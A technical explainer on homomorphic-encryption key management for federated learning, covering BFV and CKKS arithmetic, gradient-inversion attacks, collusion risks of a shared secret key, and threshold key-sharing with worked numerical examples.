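# Key management for homomorphic encryption in collaborative machine learning

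## How does homomorphic encryption protect collaborative training, and what does the key do?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, or client, trains on its own records and sends only a model update to a central server, the aggregator, which combines the updates into one shared model. Because the updates can leak the data behind them, some systems encrypt them with homomorphic encryption (HE), which allows arithmetic on encrypted values. The aggregator can then add the updates together without reading any of them. The total is also encrypted, so somebody has to hold a key that decrypts it, and most of the protection depends on who holds that key.

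### One round of training

In each round, the aggregator sends every client the current model, which for a neural network is a long list of numbers called weights. Client i, one of L clients, trains the model on its own data and sends back its updated weights, wᵢ. The aggregator computes a weighted sum, λ₁w₁ + … + λ_L·w_L, where the coefficients λ are public and each equals 1/L for a plain average. It sends the new model to the clients, and the rounds repeat until the model stops improving. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards agency, describes the averaging version, called Federated Averaging or FedAvg. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client takes one training step and sends the gradient, which measures how the error on its batch of examples changes as each weight changes.

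The aggregator only needs to add, because division by L can wait until after decryption. Addition is about the easiest operation for an encryption scheme to support.

### What a single update gives away

Each participant keeps its raw data, but the update it shares is computed from that data and can sometimes be used to recover it. Suppose the network's first layer connects every input to every neuron, and each neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. Each training example x that activates a neuron adds c·x to the gradient of that neuron's weights and c to the gradient of its bias (the neuron's constant offset), where c is a number that depends on the example. If only one example in the batch activated the neuron, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives exactly x.

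Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, turned this into a cascade. They recover the isolated examples, subtract their contribution from the gradient, and look again for neurons with one unknown example left. A server that only observed training, without tampering with the model, recovered 99.7% of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs and 94.7% of a batch of 128 from a single gradient. The conditions favoured the attacker because the test used a two-layer network, fresh random weights and one FedSGD step. Recovery fell to 17.5% at 256 photographs, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 48% at a batch size of 64.

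Another family of attacks starts from a guessed input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one the client shared. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran this kind of attack on modern image classifiers and object detectors and judged success improbable in performance-optimised configurations, even with one image in the batch. Their conclusion does not cover closed-form attacks like the cascade, or attackers who already have a good generative model of the client's data. The risk from sharing one update therefore depends heavily on the attacker, as well as on the model and batch size that the federation chooses.

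Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in Sweden in which two healthcare providers trained a model together to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project ended without an extension.

### Adding numbers without reading them

An additive HE scheme is an ordinary public-key encryption scheme with one extra operation, Add, which satisfies

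Dec(Add(Enc(v), Enc(w))) = v + w.

Anyone can run Add, because it takes no key. The two most important schemes for model averaging are BFV, which computes exactly on integers, and CKKS, which computes approximately on real numbers. For addition, the two schemes differ only in how one parameter is set and in the last step of decryption (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026, *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*).

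Both work with polynomials that have n coefficients, where n is a power of two such as 4,096. The coefficients are integers modulo a large number q, and after a multiplication every xⁿ becomes −1. For most purposes, one can treat such a polynomial as a list of n integers.

**Key generation.** The secret key s is a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. To make the public key, its owner picks a uniformly random polynomial p₁ and a noise polynomial e with small coefficients, and publishes

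pk = (p₀, p₁) = (−s·p₁ + e, p₁).

Without e, anyone could solve for s with linear algebra. Cryptographers believe that adding e makes it infeasible to tell p₀ from random. This is the ring learning with errors (RLWE) assumption, and the security of both schemes depends on it.

**Encryption.** To encrypt a message m, a client draws a fresh polynomial u with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, and two fresh noise polynomials e₀ and e₁. The ciphertext has two parts:

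ct = (c₀, c₁) = (Δm + u·p₀ + e₀, u·p₁ + e₁).

Δ is a large number, the scale, which lifts the message above the noise.

**Addition.** The aggregator adds the first parts together and the second parts together: (c₀ + c₀′, c₁ + c₁′).

**Decryption.** The key-holder computes c₀ + c₁·s modulo q. The first part contains −u·s·p₁ and the second, once multiplied by s, contains +u·s·p₁. They cancel, which leaves

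c₀ + c₁·s = Δm + (u·e + e₀ + s·e₁).

Decryption uses the secret key s to perform that cancellation. To anyone without s, the ciphertext looks random, so the aggregator learns nothing about an update except its length. Anyone with s can decrypt any ciphertext made under pk, whether it contains the sum of all the updates or just one client's.

### Noise, scale and packing

After the cancellation, the scaled message plus some noise remains. For example, let q be 10,000 and Δ be 100. One client sends 7 with noise of 12, which gives 712, and another sends 5 with noise of −9, which gives 491. The sum is 1,203. BFV divides the sum by 100 and rounds to get exactly 12, while CKKS divides without rounding and gets 12.03.

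In BFV's terms, messages are integers modulo a smaller number t, the scale is q/t rounded down, and decryption computes

m = round((t/q)·[c₀ + c₁·s]) mod t,

with the bracket taken modulo q. This is exact as long as the total noise stays safely under half of Δ. CKKS has no t. The user picks Δ to suit the precision wanted, and decryption computes

m ≈ [c₀ + c₁·s]/Δ.

The error is the noise divided by Δ. CKKS seems well suited to training because model weights are real numbers and training tolerates small errors. But the noise left in its decrypted results carries information about the key, which matters once outsiders see those results.

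A bound on the noise gives realistic parameter sizes. If every noise coefficient is at most B, then u·e and s·e₁ are each at most nB, since each coefficient of the product sums n terms. The noise in a fresh ciphertext is therefore under (2n + 1)B, and the noise in a sum of L ciphertexts is under L times that. With n = 4,096, B = 19.2 and 32 clients, the noise in the sum stays below about 5 million. For BFV with t = 2²¹, a modulus just under 2⁴⁵ gives a scale of nearly 17 million. The noise is less than half of that, so rounding always works, and each client can send signed integers of about 16 bits without the total overflowing t. For CKKS with a scale of 2⁴⁰, the error in the sum is below 0.000005.

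A larger modulus q leaves more room for noise, but at a fixed n it also makes the RLWE problem easier. Past some point n has to grow as well, and everything gets slower. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use a 92-bit modulus at n = 4,096 for 128-bit security, meaning that the best attacks should need around 2¹²⁸ operations. A 45-bit modulus is well below that size, so it has plenty of room to grow at the same n. Anything that adds a lot of noise uses up some of that room.

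Packing keeps the overhead manageable. A message is a polynomial with n coefficients, so a client puts a different weight in each coefficient, and adding two ciphertexts adds all n weights at once. An update with M weights needs M/n ciphertexts, rounded up. The 16,384,000-weight updates that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues used in their timing tests would each fill 4,000 ciphertexts at n = 4,096. With the 45-bit modulus, that is roughly 184 megabytes per client per round, compared with 33 megabytes for the same 16-bit integers unencrypted.

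### How solid the underlying problem is

Supporters of homomorphic encryption based on ring learning with errors (RLWE) have long cited resistance to quantum computers as an advantage. Anthropic weakened that claim in November 2026, when it reported a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of RLWE in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack needs far more computation than the best earlier ones against the current US post-quantum standards, which rest on related problems. The group called the attack's scale "galactic". Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

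So nobody can read encrypted model updates this way today. But the group judged how much computation the attack needs against those standards, not against HE parameters. HE uses larger parameters, where an attack that scales better has the greatest advantage, so a hospital that needs its updates to stay secret for decades has some reason for concern.

### Who might be looking

Most work in this area assumes semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol exactly but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Parties can also collude by pooling what they know. The aggregator receives every client's ciphertext, so the main danger is that it colludes with someone who has a key. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues design for nearly the worst semi-honest case, an adversary who controls the aggregator and up to L − 1 of the L clients.

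The semi-honest assumption excludes a server that alters the model before sending it out so that the updates leak more. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested this attack, on unencrypted updates. From batches of 256 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 set, a passive server recovered 21.5%, while a server that had tuned the first layer using one batch of similar images recovered 99.9%.

HE fits cross-silo federated learning more easily than cross-device, and most protocols that combine HE with federated learning are designed for cross-silo use. In the cross-silo setting, a few dependable institutions, such as hospitals or banks, train together. They know each other, sign agreements and stay online, so designers often worry less about the clients than about the aggregator. In the cross-device setting, the clients are large numbers of phones or sensors that come and go and have little computing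 power to spare.

### What encryption leaves exposed

HE provides input privacy, meaning that nobody sees an individual client's update. It does not provide output privacy, which concerns what the aggregate reveals about the training data, because somebody eventually decrypts the aggregate and reads it.

With few clients, such as the two providers in the Swedish pilot, the average reveals almost as much as the individual updates. If two hospitals average their updates, each can double the average and subtract its own update to get the other's. No encryption scheme can prevent this, because the average itself reveals the other update.

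Adding more clients helps protect the training data, but less than one might hope. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) make one of the clients the attacker. Each client receives the shared model before and after each round, so the attacker can compute the average gradient from the difference, then subtract its own share to get the average over everyone else. As in the image cascade, the attack then proposes candidate sentences, checks whether each one's gradient is present in the remainder, subtracts the confirmed ones and repeats. In a test with a small language model called Pythia-160M and four other clients holding 32 short film-review sentences each, it recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, with no false positives.

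The attack works fully only on models whose attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel in each block, and recovery approaches zero as the aggregate grows large relative to the model. Within those limits, even perfect encryption of every update would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker used only what the protocol gives each client.

The remedy is to add noise during training. When Shrikanth and colleagues added random noise to the shared gradient, exact recovery dropped to zero at every noise level they tried. Differential privacy formalizes this approach by calibrating the noise so that the output provably reveals little about any one person's data. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* ranks it as the strongest known form of output privacy. Each client can add its share of the noise before encrypting, so differential privacy is easy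 to combine with homomorphic encryption. The noise reduces accuracy, especially in large neural networks.

### Somebody must decrypt

Under HE, the aggregator can do its whole job without a key. This is an advantage over secure-aggregation methods in which clients add random masks that cancel in the sum, because those methods normally leave the server with a readable total. But clients can't use an encrypted model for the next round of training, so someone has to decrypt it with the secret key s after every round.

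NIST describes the simplest arrangement, in which an extra participant holds the secret key, decrypts only aggregates and never colludes with the aggregator. Such a participant is hard to find. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao et al., 2023), a system for encrypted federated training, gives every client a copy of the key by default, but this lets the aggregator and any one client together read everybody's updates. RLWE permits other arrangements because the key enters decryption only through the product c₁·s. If s is split into pieces that add up to it, c₁·s is the sum of the products of c₁ with each piece. The remaining question is how to divide the power to decrypt so that the clients can decrypt the aggregate every round and nobody can decrypt anything else.

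## Why is one shared key a single point of compromise?

The simplest policy is to keep the key whole and decide who gets a copy. The table lists the usual choices. Its last row covers vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different data about the same people, such as a bank's loan records and a retailer's purchase records. A coordinator may help them train a joint model.

| Who holds the secret key | What the holder can read | Who can break the protection |
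|---|---|---|
| Every client | The total in each round, and any single update whose ciphertext the client obtains | The aggregator with any one client |
| A separate key authority | The total, if the authority does the decrypting, and any other ciphertext it obtains | The aggregator with the authority, and also the aggregator with any one client if the authority hands out copies |
| The aggregator | Every update and every total | The aggregator alone |
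| A coordinator, with vertically split data | Whatever the data-holders send it, usually gradients, which they may mask first | The coordinator with either data-holder |

### Where real systems keep the key

Many cross-silo systems have a good reason to give every client a copy of the secret key. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) required that only the participating organisations see the trained model, which rules out a server that can decrypt. The aggregator picks one client at random as the leader, which generates the key pair and sends it to all the other clients over connections secured with TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic. BatchCrypt used Paillier, an older additive scheme not based on RLWE, but the choice of scheme doesn't affect who can decrypt.

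In FedML-HE, a separate server called the key authority generates the keys. Jin and colleagues assume that this server does not collude with the aggregator. Adding the key authority increases the number of parties that have handled the secret key, because the clients still get their copies. The security proof also assumes that the adversary may corrupt any set of clients or the aggregator, but not both. The proof is sound under that assumption, but it does not cover the most important case, in which the adversary corrupts the aggregator and at least one client.

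Newer designs also give every client the same secret key. Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*, present pFedCKKS, a framework for federations of 2 to 100 organisations in which each client gets a model adapted to its own data. A leader, either a client that the server elects or a trusted third party, generates the keys and sends the secret key to every client. The server gets only the public key and a key for computing on ciphertexts. Saengtong and colleagues assume that all the clients are honest and that none colludes with the server.

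Commercial tools work in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* describes a set-up for hospitals in which the clients hold the keys and the server holds none. In NVIDIA FLARE, the company's federated-learning toolkit, a provisioning program prepares a start-up package for each site. It puts the public and secret keys in the clients' packages but not in the server's, using a component documented in NVIDIA's *nvflare.lighter.impl.he module*. Whoever runs the program therefore also handles the secret key and has to be trusted to delete it.

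Homomorphic encryption loses most of its purpose if the aggregator holds the key. In *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption and Flower*, the user mohammad presents a demonstration app in which the server adds the encrypted updates and then decrypts only the total. Clients have to trust the server to do this, because the same key can also decrypt each update. The encryption still protects the updates on their way to the server, but TLS does that with less computation.

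In vertical training the key has to be held elsewhere, because the parties exchange encrypted intermediate results and neither may read the other's. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (2017) gives the private key to a coordinator, C. Encryption then protects the data of parties A and B from each other but not from C, so their only protection from C is to send it nothing they consider private. In the version that *Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) describes, A and B add random masks to their encrypted gradients, and C decrypts the masked values and returns them. In a variant without a coordinator, the party that owns the labels (the outcomes the model learns to predict) takes over C's role.

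Privacy then depends on the coordinator, C, being independent of the participants, and often it isn't. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) notes that one of the participants usually deploys and maintains the coordinator. That participant has the private key as well as its own view of the protocol.

### One client and the aggregator

Suppose ten hospitals each hold a copy of s, and a cloud company runs the aggregator. In every round the aggregator receives ten ciphertexts (c₀, c₁), one from each hospital, and can read none of them. Hospital 4 has s but receives only the encrypted total. If those two cooperate, hospital 4's key and hospital 7's ciphertext give

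c₀ + c₁·s = Δw₇ + noise,

and dividing by Δ yields hospital 7's whole update. The same calculation opens the other eight. This is ordinary decryption, so nobody has to break any cryptography, and both colluders can go on following the protocol to the letter. The remaining hospitals would notice nothing.

Sending the aggregator the key also takes very little traffic. At n = 4,096, the secret key fits in about one kilobyte, while one encrypted update takes 184 megabytes. Hospital 4 can email its key to the aggregator once, and the aggregator can then decrypt updates itself without contacting the hospital again.

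That email also exposes past updates. Modern messaging systems change keys constantly, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last month's messages. A federation that keeps one key throughout training has no such protection. With ten clients and 100 rounds, an aggregator that saved every upload would have 184 gigabytes of ciphertext, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. If the aggregator ever obtains s, even years after training ends, it can decrypt all 1,000 updates and run the gradient attacks described earlier on each one.

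Collusion among clients alone is much less dangerous. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues show that if each client has a private channel to the aggregator, even L − 1 clients who pool everything learn no more than the total and their own updates reveal. They hold the key but have no other client's individual ciphertext to decrypt.

### A client that listens in

Clients that share a key need private channels to the aggregator, because a client that intercepts another's upload can decrypt it without the aggregator's help. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack on a system designed for weak devices. To save work, a client called Alice encrypts her weights with PASTA, a fast conventional cipher, and encrypts only the short PASTA key with BFV. The server later converts the weights into BFV ciphertexts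 without reading them. Another client, Eve, intercepts both of Alice's ciphertexts. Because Eve has the same BFV secret key as Alice, she can decrypt the PASTA key and use it to decrypt the weights.

Costa and colleagues propose two repairs. In one, Alice adds a mask to her PASTA key before encrypting it, and the server, which knows the mask, removes it without decrypting the key. In the other, Alice encrypts the encrypted PASTA key again with the server's RSA public key. Both repairs prevent Eve from recovering Alice's PASTA key. In a test with 12 clients on the MNIST digits, both preserved the model's accuracy, with negligible overhead for masking and modest overhead for RSA.

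With either repair, a trusted authority still generates one BFV key pair that all the clients share, and Costa and colleagues still assume that the server and the clients do not collude. A colluding server could remove the mask or the RSA layer, as it does in normal operation, and pass the rest to Eve. In effect, the repairs give the PASTA key a private channel, as TLS would for the entire upload.

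Private channels are easy to set up between hospitals with wired connections but harder to set up over radio. Ayli and Harris (2026), in *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels*, study devices that send encrypted updates over a shared wireless channel. They reject single-key encryption because curious clients hold the secret key, and instead give each device its own secret key. Even on a wired network, TLS protects the ciphertexts only until they reach the server, where they may be copied into logs and backups. Anyone who obtains those copies and the shared key s can decrypt them, as Eve could.

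### Ten copies, ten chances to lose one

So far somebody has had to misbehave, but a copy can also be stolen. Suppose that each of ten clients has a 2% chance per year of losing its key to a thief, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that nobody loses it is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance that at least one copy leaks is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.183,

or about 18%. At the upper end of the range that pFedCKKS is meant for, 100 clients, it is 87%. A single authority with equally good security, keeping the only copy, would have a 2% chance. Each organisation could reasonably call its own security good, and the federation as a whole would still be in poor shape.

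The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that thefts from different clients are independent. If all ten clients run the same software, one flaw may expose all ten copies together. With a 2% risk for each client, the true chance that at least one copy is stolen can be anywhere from 2%, if the thefts always coincide, to 20%, if they never do. Shared flaws therefore make the 18% somewhat pessimistic. If the key is instead split into ten pieces and a thief needs all of them, assuming independence makes the estimate too optimistic. It puts the chance of theft at about one in 10¹⁷, but one flaw common to all ten clients could raise it to 2%.

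The 18% is the chance that the key is stolen, and a thief also needs ciphertexts to read the updates. But the aggregator has all the ciphertexts, and the federation encrypted its updates because it did not trust the aggregator. It therefore makes little sense to rely on the aggregator's good behaviour to protect the updates once the key is stolen.

Recovering from a compromise is awkward because every hospital holds the same secret key. Suppose hospital 4 leaves the federation, or finds malware on the machine where it trains. The others can't revoke only hospital 4's copy, because the same key decrypts everyone's ciphertexts. They have to generate a new key pair, deliver the new secret key privately to each of the nine remaining hospitals, and switch every client to the new public key. They also have to decrypt and re-encrypt any encrypted model they want to keep. The new keys protect only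 later rounds, because anyone who still has the old secret key can read whatever the aggregator saved under it. If a key leaks and nobody knows how, the key itself doesn't show which hospital it came from.

### When one key is good enough

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues propose a replacement for single-key HE, but still call it the "simplest, most efficient" choice when channels are private and no one colludes. Each client can decrypt without waiting for the others or exchanging further messages. If one client drops out, the rest can continue. Because all clients hold the same key, they need no extra noise to hide it from one another. The recommendation depends on the aggregator never receiving the decrypted result, because in some schemes that result can reveal the key.

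A federation may go without encryption if the overhead is too high. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020, from contacts at the Chinese bank WeBank, that most of the bank's federated-learning applications could not handle the overhead of encrypted gradients. The bank left gradients unencrypted where the privacy requirements were looser, for example between departments or with trustworthy partners. Paillier caused much of the overhead, and RLWE schemes are far faster, but a federation that finds a distributed key too troublesome may well go without encryption too.

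The assumption of no collusion can also be fair. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues accept the agreements between hospitals as a reason to trust them, and Saengtong and colleagues argue that organisations subject to privacy rules have little incentive to cheat. Two organisations would have to breach their contracts together to break the protection on purpose, and each would risk a great deal for data it may not much want.

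This argument is convincing for deliberate collusion but much less so for other threats. A contract does not stop malware, and it may not deter an employee from copying a one-kilobyte key file. The argument also assumes that the aggregator is a separate organisation. If one of the hospitals hosts the server, as participants in vertical training often host the coordinator, that hospital has all the ciphertexts and the key from the start and can decrypt the updates without colluding with anyone. A shared key is defensible where an outside company runs the server, the clients are few and well run, and the updates lose their sensitivity within a few years.

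### Partial repairs

A key authority that does the decrypting itself, as in the arrangement NIST describes, reduces ten copies of the decryption key to one. No one needs a new key when a client leaves, and a thief has only one target, which is probably better defended. But the authority must be online in every round and can read all the intermediate models, which conflicts with the requirement that outsiders never see them. The authority also can't tell from a ciphertext whether it holds the total or one client's update, so a server that submits the wrong ciphertext could get an individual update decrypted.

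*Skefl* (Zhao, 2022) gives all clients the same key pair and splits up the ciphertexts instead. Suppose that at most f of the n = 2f + 1 clients collude with the server, so that most are honest. Each client splits its encrypted update into f + 1 random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one, and sends the other f to randomly chosen clients. Every client then adds the pieces it holds and uploads only the encrypted sum. The server adds the uploads to get the encrypted total but never has any one client's complete ciphertext, so a colluding client should have nothing useful to decrypt.

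The drawback is traffic between clients, which HE otherwise avoids. In every round, 11 clients exchange 55 pieces, each as large as a full encrypted update, and 101 clients exchange 5,050. On a ten-machine cluster, Zhao measured an aggregation overhead of 24% to 38% of the time that plain FedAvg takes. The test had ten clients with a tenth of them active per round, which would be one client at a time, so it gives little idea of how the scheme performs when all clients take part.

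A more serious gap in the security argument is that Zhao's theorem covers an attacker who sees the uploads but has no key, whereas the protocol is meant to stop attackers who have the key. In the smallest case, there are three clients, A, B and C, and C colludes with the server. Each client sends one piece to one of the other two, chosen at random. A quarter of the time, A and B both choose C. A's upload then contains A's remaining piece and nothing else that C doesn't already know. C decrypts the upload with the shared key, adds the piece that A sent, and has A's complete update. If the clients choose again in every round, the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds is 94%. The chance falls quickly in larger federations but never reaches zero. With eleven clients, five of them corrupt, it is about one in 8,000 per client per round. The protocol also fails if more than half the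 clients collude.

Proxy re-encryption is another candidate. A proxy uses a conversion key to turn a ciphertext under one key into a ciphertext under another, without reading the message. In a federation, the clients would all encrypt under one public key, the aggregator would add the updates, and the proxy would convert the total separately for each client, who would decrypt it with a key that nobody else has. To remove a client, the proxy would delete that client's conversion key, and the others would continue as before. Jin and colleagues name proxy re-encryption as one possible basis for a more decentralised FedML-HE, which they leave to future work.

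Proxy re-encryption would fix revocation but not collusion. Somebody still has to hold the shared secret key s to make the conversion keys. The proxy can also convert a single client's update as easily as the total, so if the aggregator acts as the proxy, it can again collude with one client to read every client's update. The usual RLWE constructions are weaker still, because the conversion key is essentially s encrypted under the receiving client's key. A client that obtains its own conversion key can decrypt it to recover s.

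The weakness is letting one machine do the conversion. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models jointly under encryption, includes a similar operation that turns a ciphertext under the shared public key into one that only a chosen party can open. No party ever assembles the secret key. Each client has a share, and enough share-holders must cooperate to do the conversion, so the aggregator and one client can't do it alone.

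## How can clients share a key that nobody holds?

In threshold homomorphic encryption (threshold HE), everybody encrypts under one public key, and the matching secret key exists only as shares. In the simplest and strictest kind, each of the L clients keeps one share, and all of them must take part to decrypt anything. The clients don't need to trust anyone to split the key, because they create the shares first and never combine them.

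### Where the idea came from

Cryptographers were splitting decryption keys long before collaborative machine learning. In an electronic election, whoever holds the key can decrypt individual ballots as well as the final count. *Sharing Decryption in the Context of Voting or Lotteries*, by Fouque, Poupard and Stern, observed that knowing the secret key "gives a huge power" and proposed sharing it among many parties. The paper gave the first threshold version of Paillier, the additive scheme that BatchCrypt later used. Each party computes a decryption share from the ciphertext and its own piece of the key, and the shares are combined to recover the plaintext. *Tiresias*, by Friedman, Marmor and colleagues, lists uses of threshold Paillier ranging from secure voting to general computation on private inputs.

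*A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Truex, Steinke and colleagues, 2019) applied threshold homomorphic encryption to model training. One of its examples is three hospitals in the same city, with different owners, that want a joint model of cancer risk. A federation of n clients chooses t, the minimum number of clients it trusts not to collude, and requires n − t + 1 clients to decrypt. With ten hospitals and t = 5, decryption takes six hospitals, so five colluders can't decrypt anything. The hospitals encrypt their updates, and the aggregator adds them, sends the encrypted total to six hospitals, and combines the partial decryptions they return.

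Truex and colleagues also used the encryption to reduce the noise that differential privacy requires. If the aggregator could read each hospital's update, each hospital would have to add the full amount of noise. When the hospitals decrypt only the total, their noise adds up, so each can divide the variance of its noise by t − 1. At t = 5, each hospital adds a quarter of the full variance. Five colluders can subtract their own noise, but the other five hospitals' noise still amounts to 5/4 of the required variance. The reduction shrinks as the federation trusts fewer of its members, and disappears at t = 2.

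Truex and colleagues assume "secure key distribution" but don't specify who hands out the pieces of the key. With Paillier, it is hard to avoid relying on someone to do this, because the public key contains the product of two secret primes. To make the key themselves, clients would have to multiply primes that none of them knows.

Keys built on learning with errors (LWE) are much easier to make jointly. LWE is older than RLWE and uses vectors and matrices instead of polynomials. *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) builds on the observation that the sum of several LWE key pairs is also a valid key pair. Each party can therefore make its own pair and publish the public key, and the sum of these public keys serves as the shared public key. The shared secret key is the sum of the parties' secret keys.

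Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues extended this to RLWE and the BFV scheme in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (2021). They released it, along with a CKKS version, in the open-source library Lattigo, which is now the usual starting point for threshold HE in federated averaging.

### Making the public key together

The clients do the setup once, before training. Client i draws a secret share skᵢ exactly as it would draw a whole secret key if it were working alone. The clients also need one random polynomial p₁ that is the same for all of them. In the Lattigo implementation, each party computes p₁ with a hash function from a common seed, so nobody picks it by hand. Client i then draws a small noise polynomial eᵢ and publishes

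p₀,ᵢ = −p₁·skᵢ + eᵢ.

This is an ordinary RLWE public key, and it hides skᵢ as well as any other would. Anyone can add up the L published values:

p₀ = p₀,₁ + … + p₀,L = −p₁·(sk₁ + … + sk_L) + (e₁ + … + e_L).

The pair (p₀, p₁) is the collective public key. It has the same form as a single-key public key, with s replaced by the sum sk = sk₁ + … + sk_L, which nobody has computed or will ever need to compute.

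The addition works because all the clients use the same p₁. If each used a different polynomial, the products would not combine into one product with sk. p₁ must also look random. Suppose the clients work with plain numbers modulo 10,000 and p₁ = 1,000. A client with share 3 and noise 1 would publish −3,000 + 1, which is 7,001 modulo 10,000, and anyone could work out that the share is 3.

Encryption and addition work as they do with a single key. Each client encrypts its update under (p₀, p₁), and the aggregator adds the ciphertexts to get an encrypted total (c₀, c₁). Decryption is the step that changes. Each client receives c₁ and returns its partial decryption,

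hᵢ = skᵢ·c₁ + noise.

Adding all of these to c₀ gives

c₀ + h₁ + … + h_L = c₀ + sk·c₁ + noise = Δ·(sum of the updates) + noise,

and the last step is BFV's rounding or CKKS's division. The products skᵢ·c₁ add up to sk·c₁, so the clients get the effect of the whole key without assembling it.

Each client must add fresh noise to hᵢ, because otherwise anyone who knew c₁ could divide by it to recover skᵢ. This noise must be far larger than the noise elsewhere in the scheme, because decrypted results can leak the key.

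### An example to check by hand

The following example has two clients. It uses single numbers instead of polynomials, and its secrets are slightly larger than the usual −1, 0 or 1. The modulus q is 10,000, the scale Δ is 100 and p₁ is 1,234.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Sum modulo 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret share | 3 | 5 | 8, which nobody computes |
| Published p₀,ᵢ | 6,299 | 3,831 | 130 |
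| Update | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Ciphertext | (1,331, 1,234) | (960, 2,469) | (2,291, 3,703) |
| Partial decryption of the total | 1,111 | 8,514 | 9,625 |

Working modulo 10,000, client 1 publishes −3 × 1,234 + 1 = 6,299 and client 2 publishes −5 × 1,234 + 1 = 3,831. These add up to 130, so the collective public key is (130, 1,234).

To encrypt 12, client 1 draws u = 1 and computes 1,200 + 130 + 1 = 1,331 for the first part and 1,234, with no noise, for the second. Client 2 draws u = 2 and computes 700 + 260 = 960 for the first part and 2,468 + 1 = 2,469 for the second. The aggregator adds the matching parts to get (2,291, 3,703).

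Both clients then receive 3,703. Client 1 multiplies it by 3 and adds noise of 2, which gives 1,111 modulo 10,000. Client 2 multiplies it by 5 and adds noise of −1, which gives 8,514. The final sum is

2,291 + 1,111 + 8,514 = 11,916,

or 1,916 modulo 10,000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 19.

The sum of the shares is larger than an ordinary secret key, which takes up some of the room for noise. With L clients, the coefficients of sk can range from −L to L, and the noise in the public key can also be L times larger. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2024) bounds the noise in a fresh ciphertext by (2nL + 1)B, compared with (2n + 1)B for a single key. For 32 clients with n = 4,096 and B = 19.2, the noise in the total could reach about 161 million, up from a single-key bound of 5 million.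 The BFV modulus from the earlier example would have to grow from 45 bits to 50, which makes every ciphertext about a ninth larger. The partial decryptions add further noise, which these figures don't include.

### What L − 1 colluders can do with a ciphertext

Suppose that the aggregator and every client but one pool what they know. Let S be the sum of the colluders' shares and sk_h the share of the one honest client. The colluders have the honest client's ciphertext, (c₀, c₁) = (Δm + u·p₀ + e₀, u·p₁ + e₁), and they can carry out their own part of the decryption:

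c₀ + S·c₁ = Δm + u·(p₀ + S·p₁) + e₀ + S·e₁.

The bracket simplifies, because adding S·p₁ to p₀ cancels the colluders' shares:

p₀ + S·p₁ = −p₁·sk_h + (e₁ + … + e_L).

This is a public key for sk_h alone, with slightly more noise than usual. After removing their own contributions, the colluders are left with an encryption of m under the honest client's key. To read it, they would have to break ordinary single-key RLWE.

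In the toy example, client 2 and the aggregator would compute 1,331 + 5 × 1,234 = 7,501 and be missing only 3 × 1,234. With numbers this small, they could guess the 3. At n = 4,096, the number of possible shares has nearly 2,000 digits. The best attacks do much better than guessing, but the parameters make those infeasible too.

Mouchet and colleagues state the guarantee for any group of up to L − 1 semi-honest parties. Given encryptions of two different messages, the group can tell them apart with an advantage of at most 2^−λ, where λ is the security level, typically 128. Asharov and colleagues proved a related result for LWE against a slightly stronger attacker, who sees the honest party's public key before choosing its own. The result requires extra noise in the ciphertexts, and the attacker must know a valid share corresponding to whatever it publishes. Semi-honest clients always meet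 this second condition because they generate their keys as instructed.

For the ten hospitals, this removes the problem with the shared key. Previously, Hospital 4 could give the cloud company a one-kilobyte file that could decrypt everyone's updates. Now decryption requires all ten shares, so each hospital can block the decryption of its own update, whatever the others do.

The clients also no longer need private channels to the aggregator. The protocols of Mouchet and colleagues need channels that prove who sent a message, but all the messages can be public, including the partial decryptions. If Eve intercepted Alice's weights again, she would see only a ciphertext that her own share can't decrypt.

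But a hospital can also block decryption without meaning to. If it is offline or has lost its share, the other nine can't decrypt the total.

### What they learn from the total

The colluders take part in the training, so they also see the decrypted total and can subtract their own updates from it, just as either of two hospitals can with a plain average. In the toy example, client 2 subtracts its own 7 from the total of 19 to get client 1's update. In a federation of any size, L − 1 colluders can do the same without using the honest client's ciphertext.

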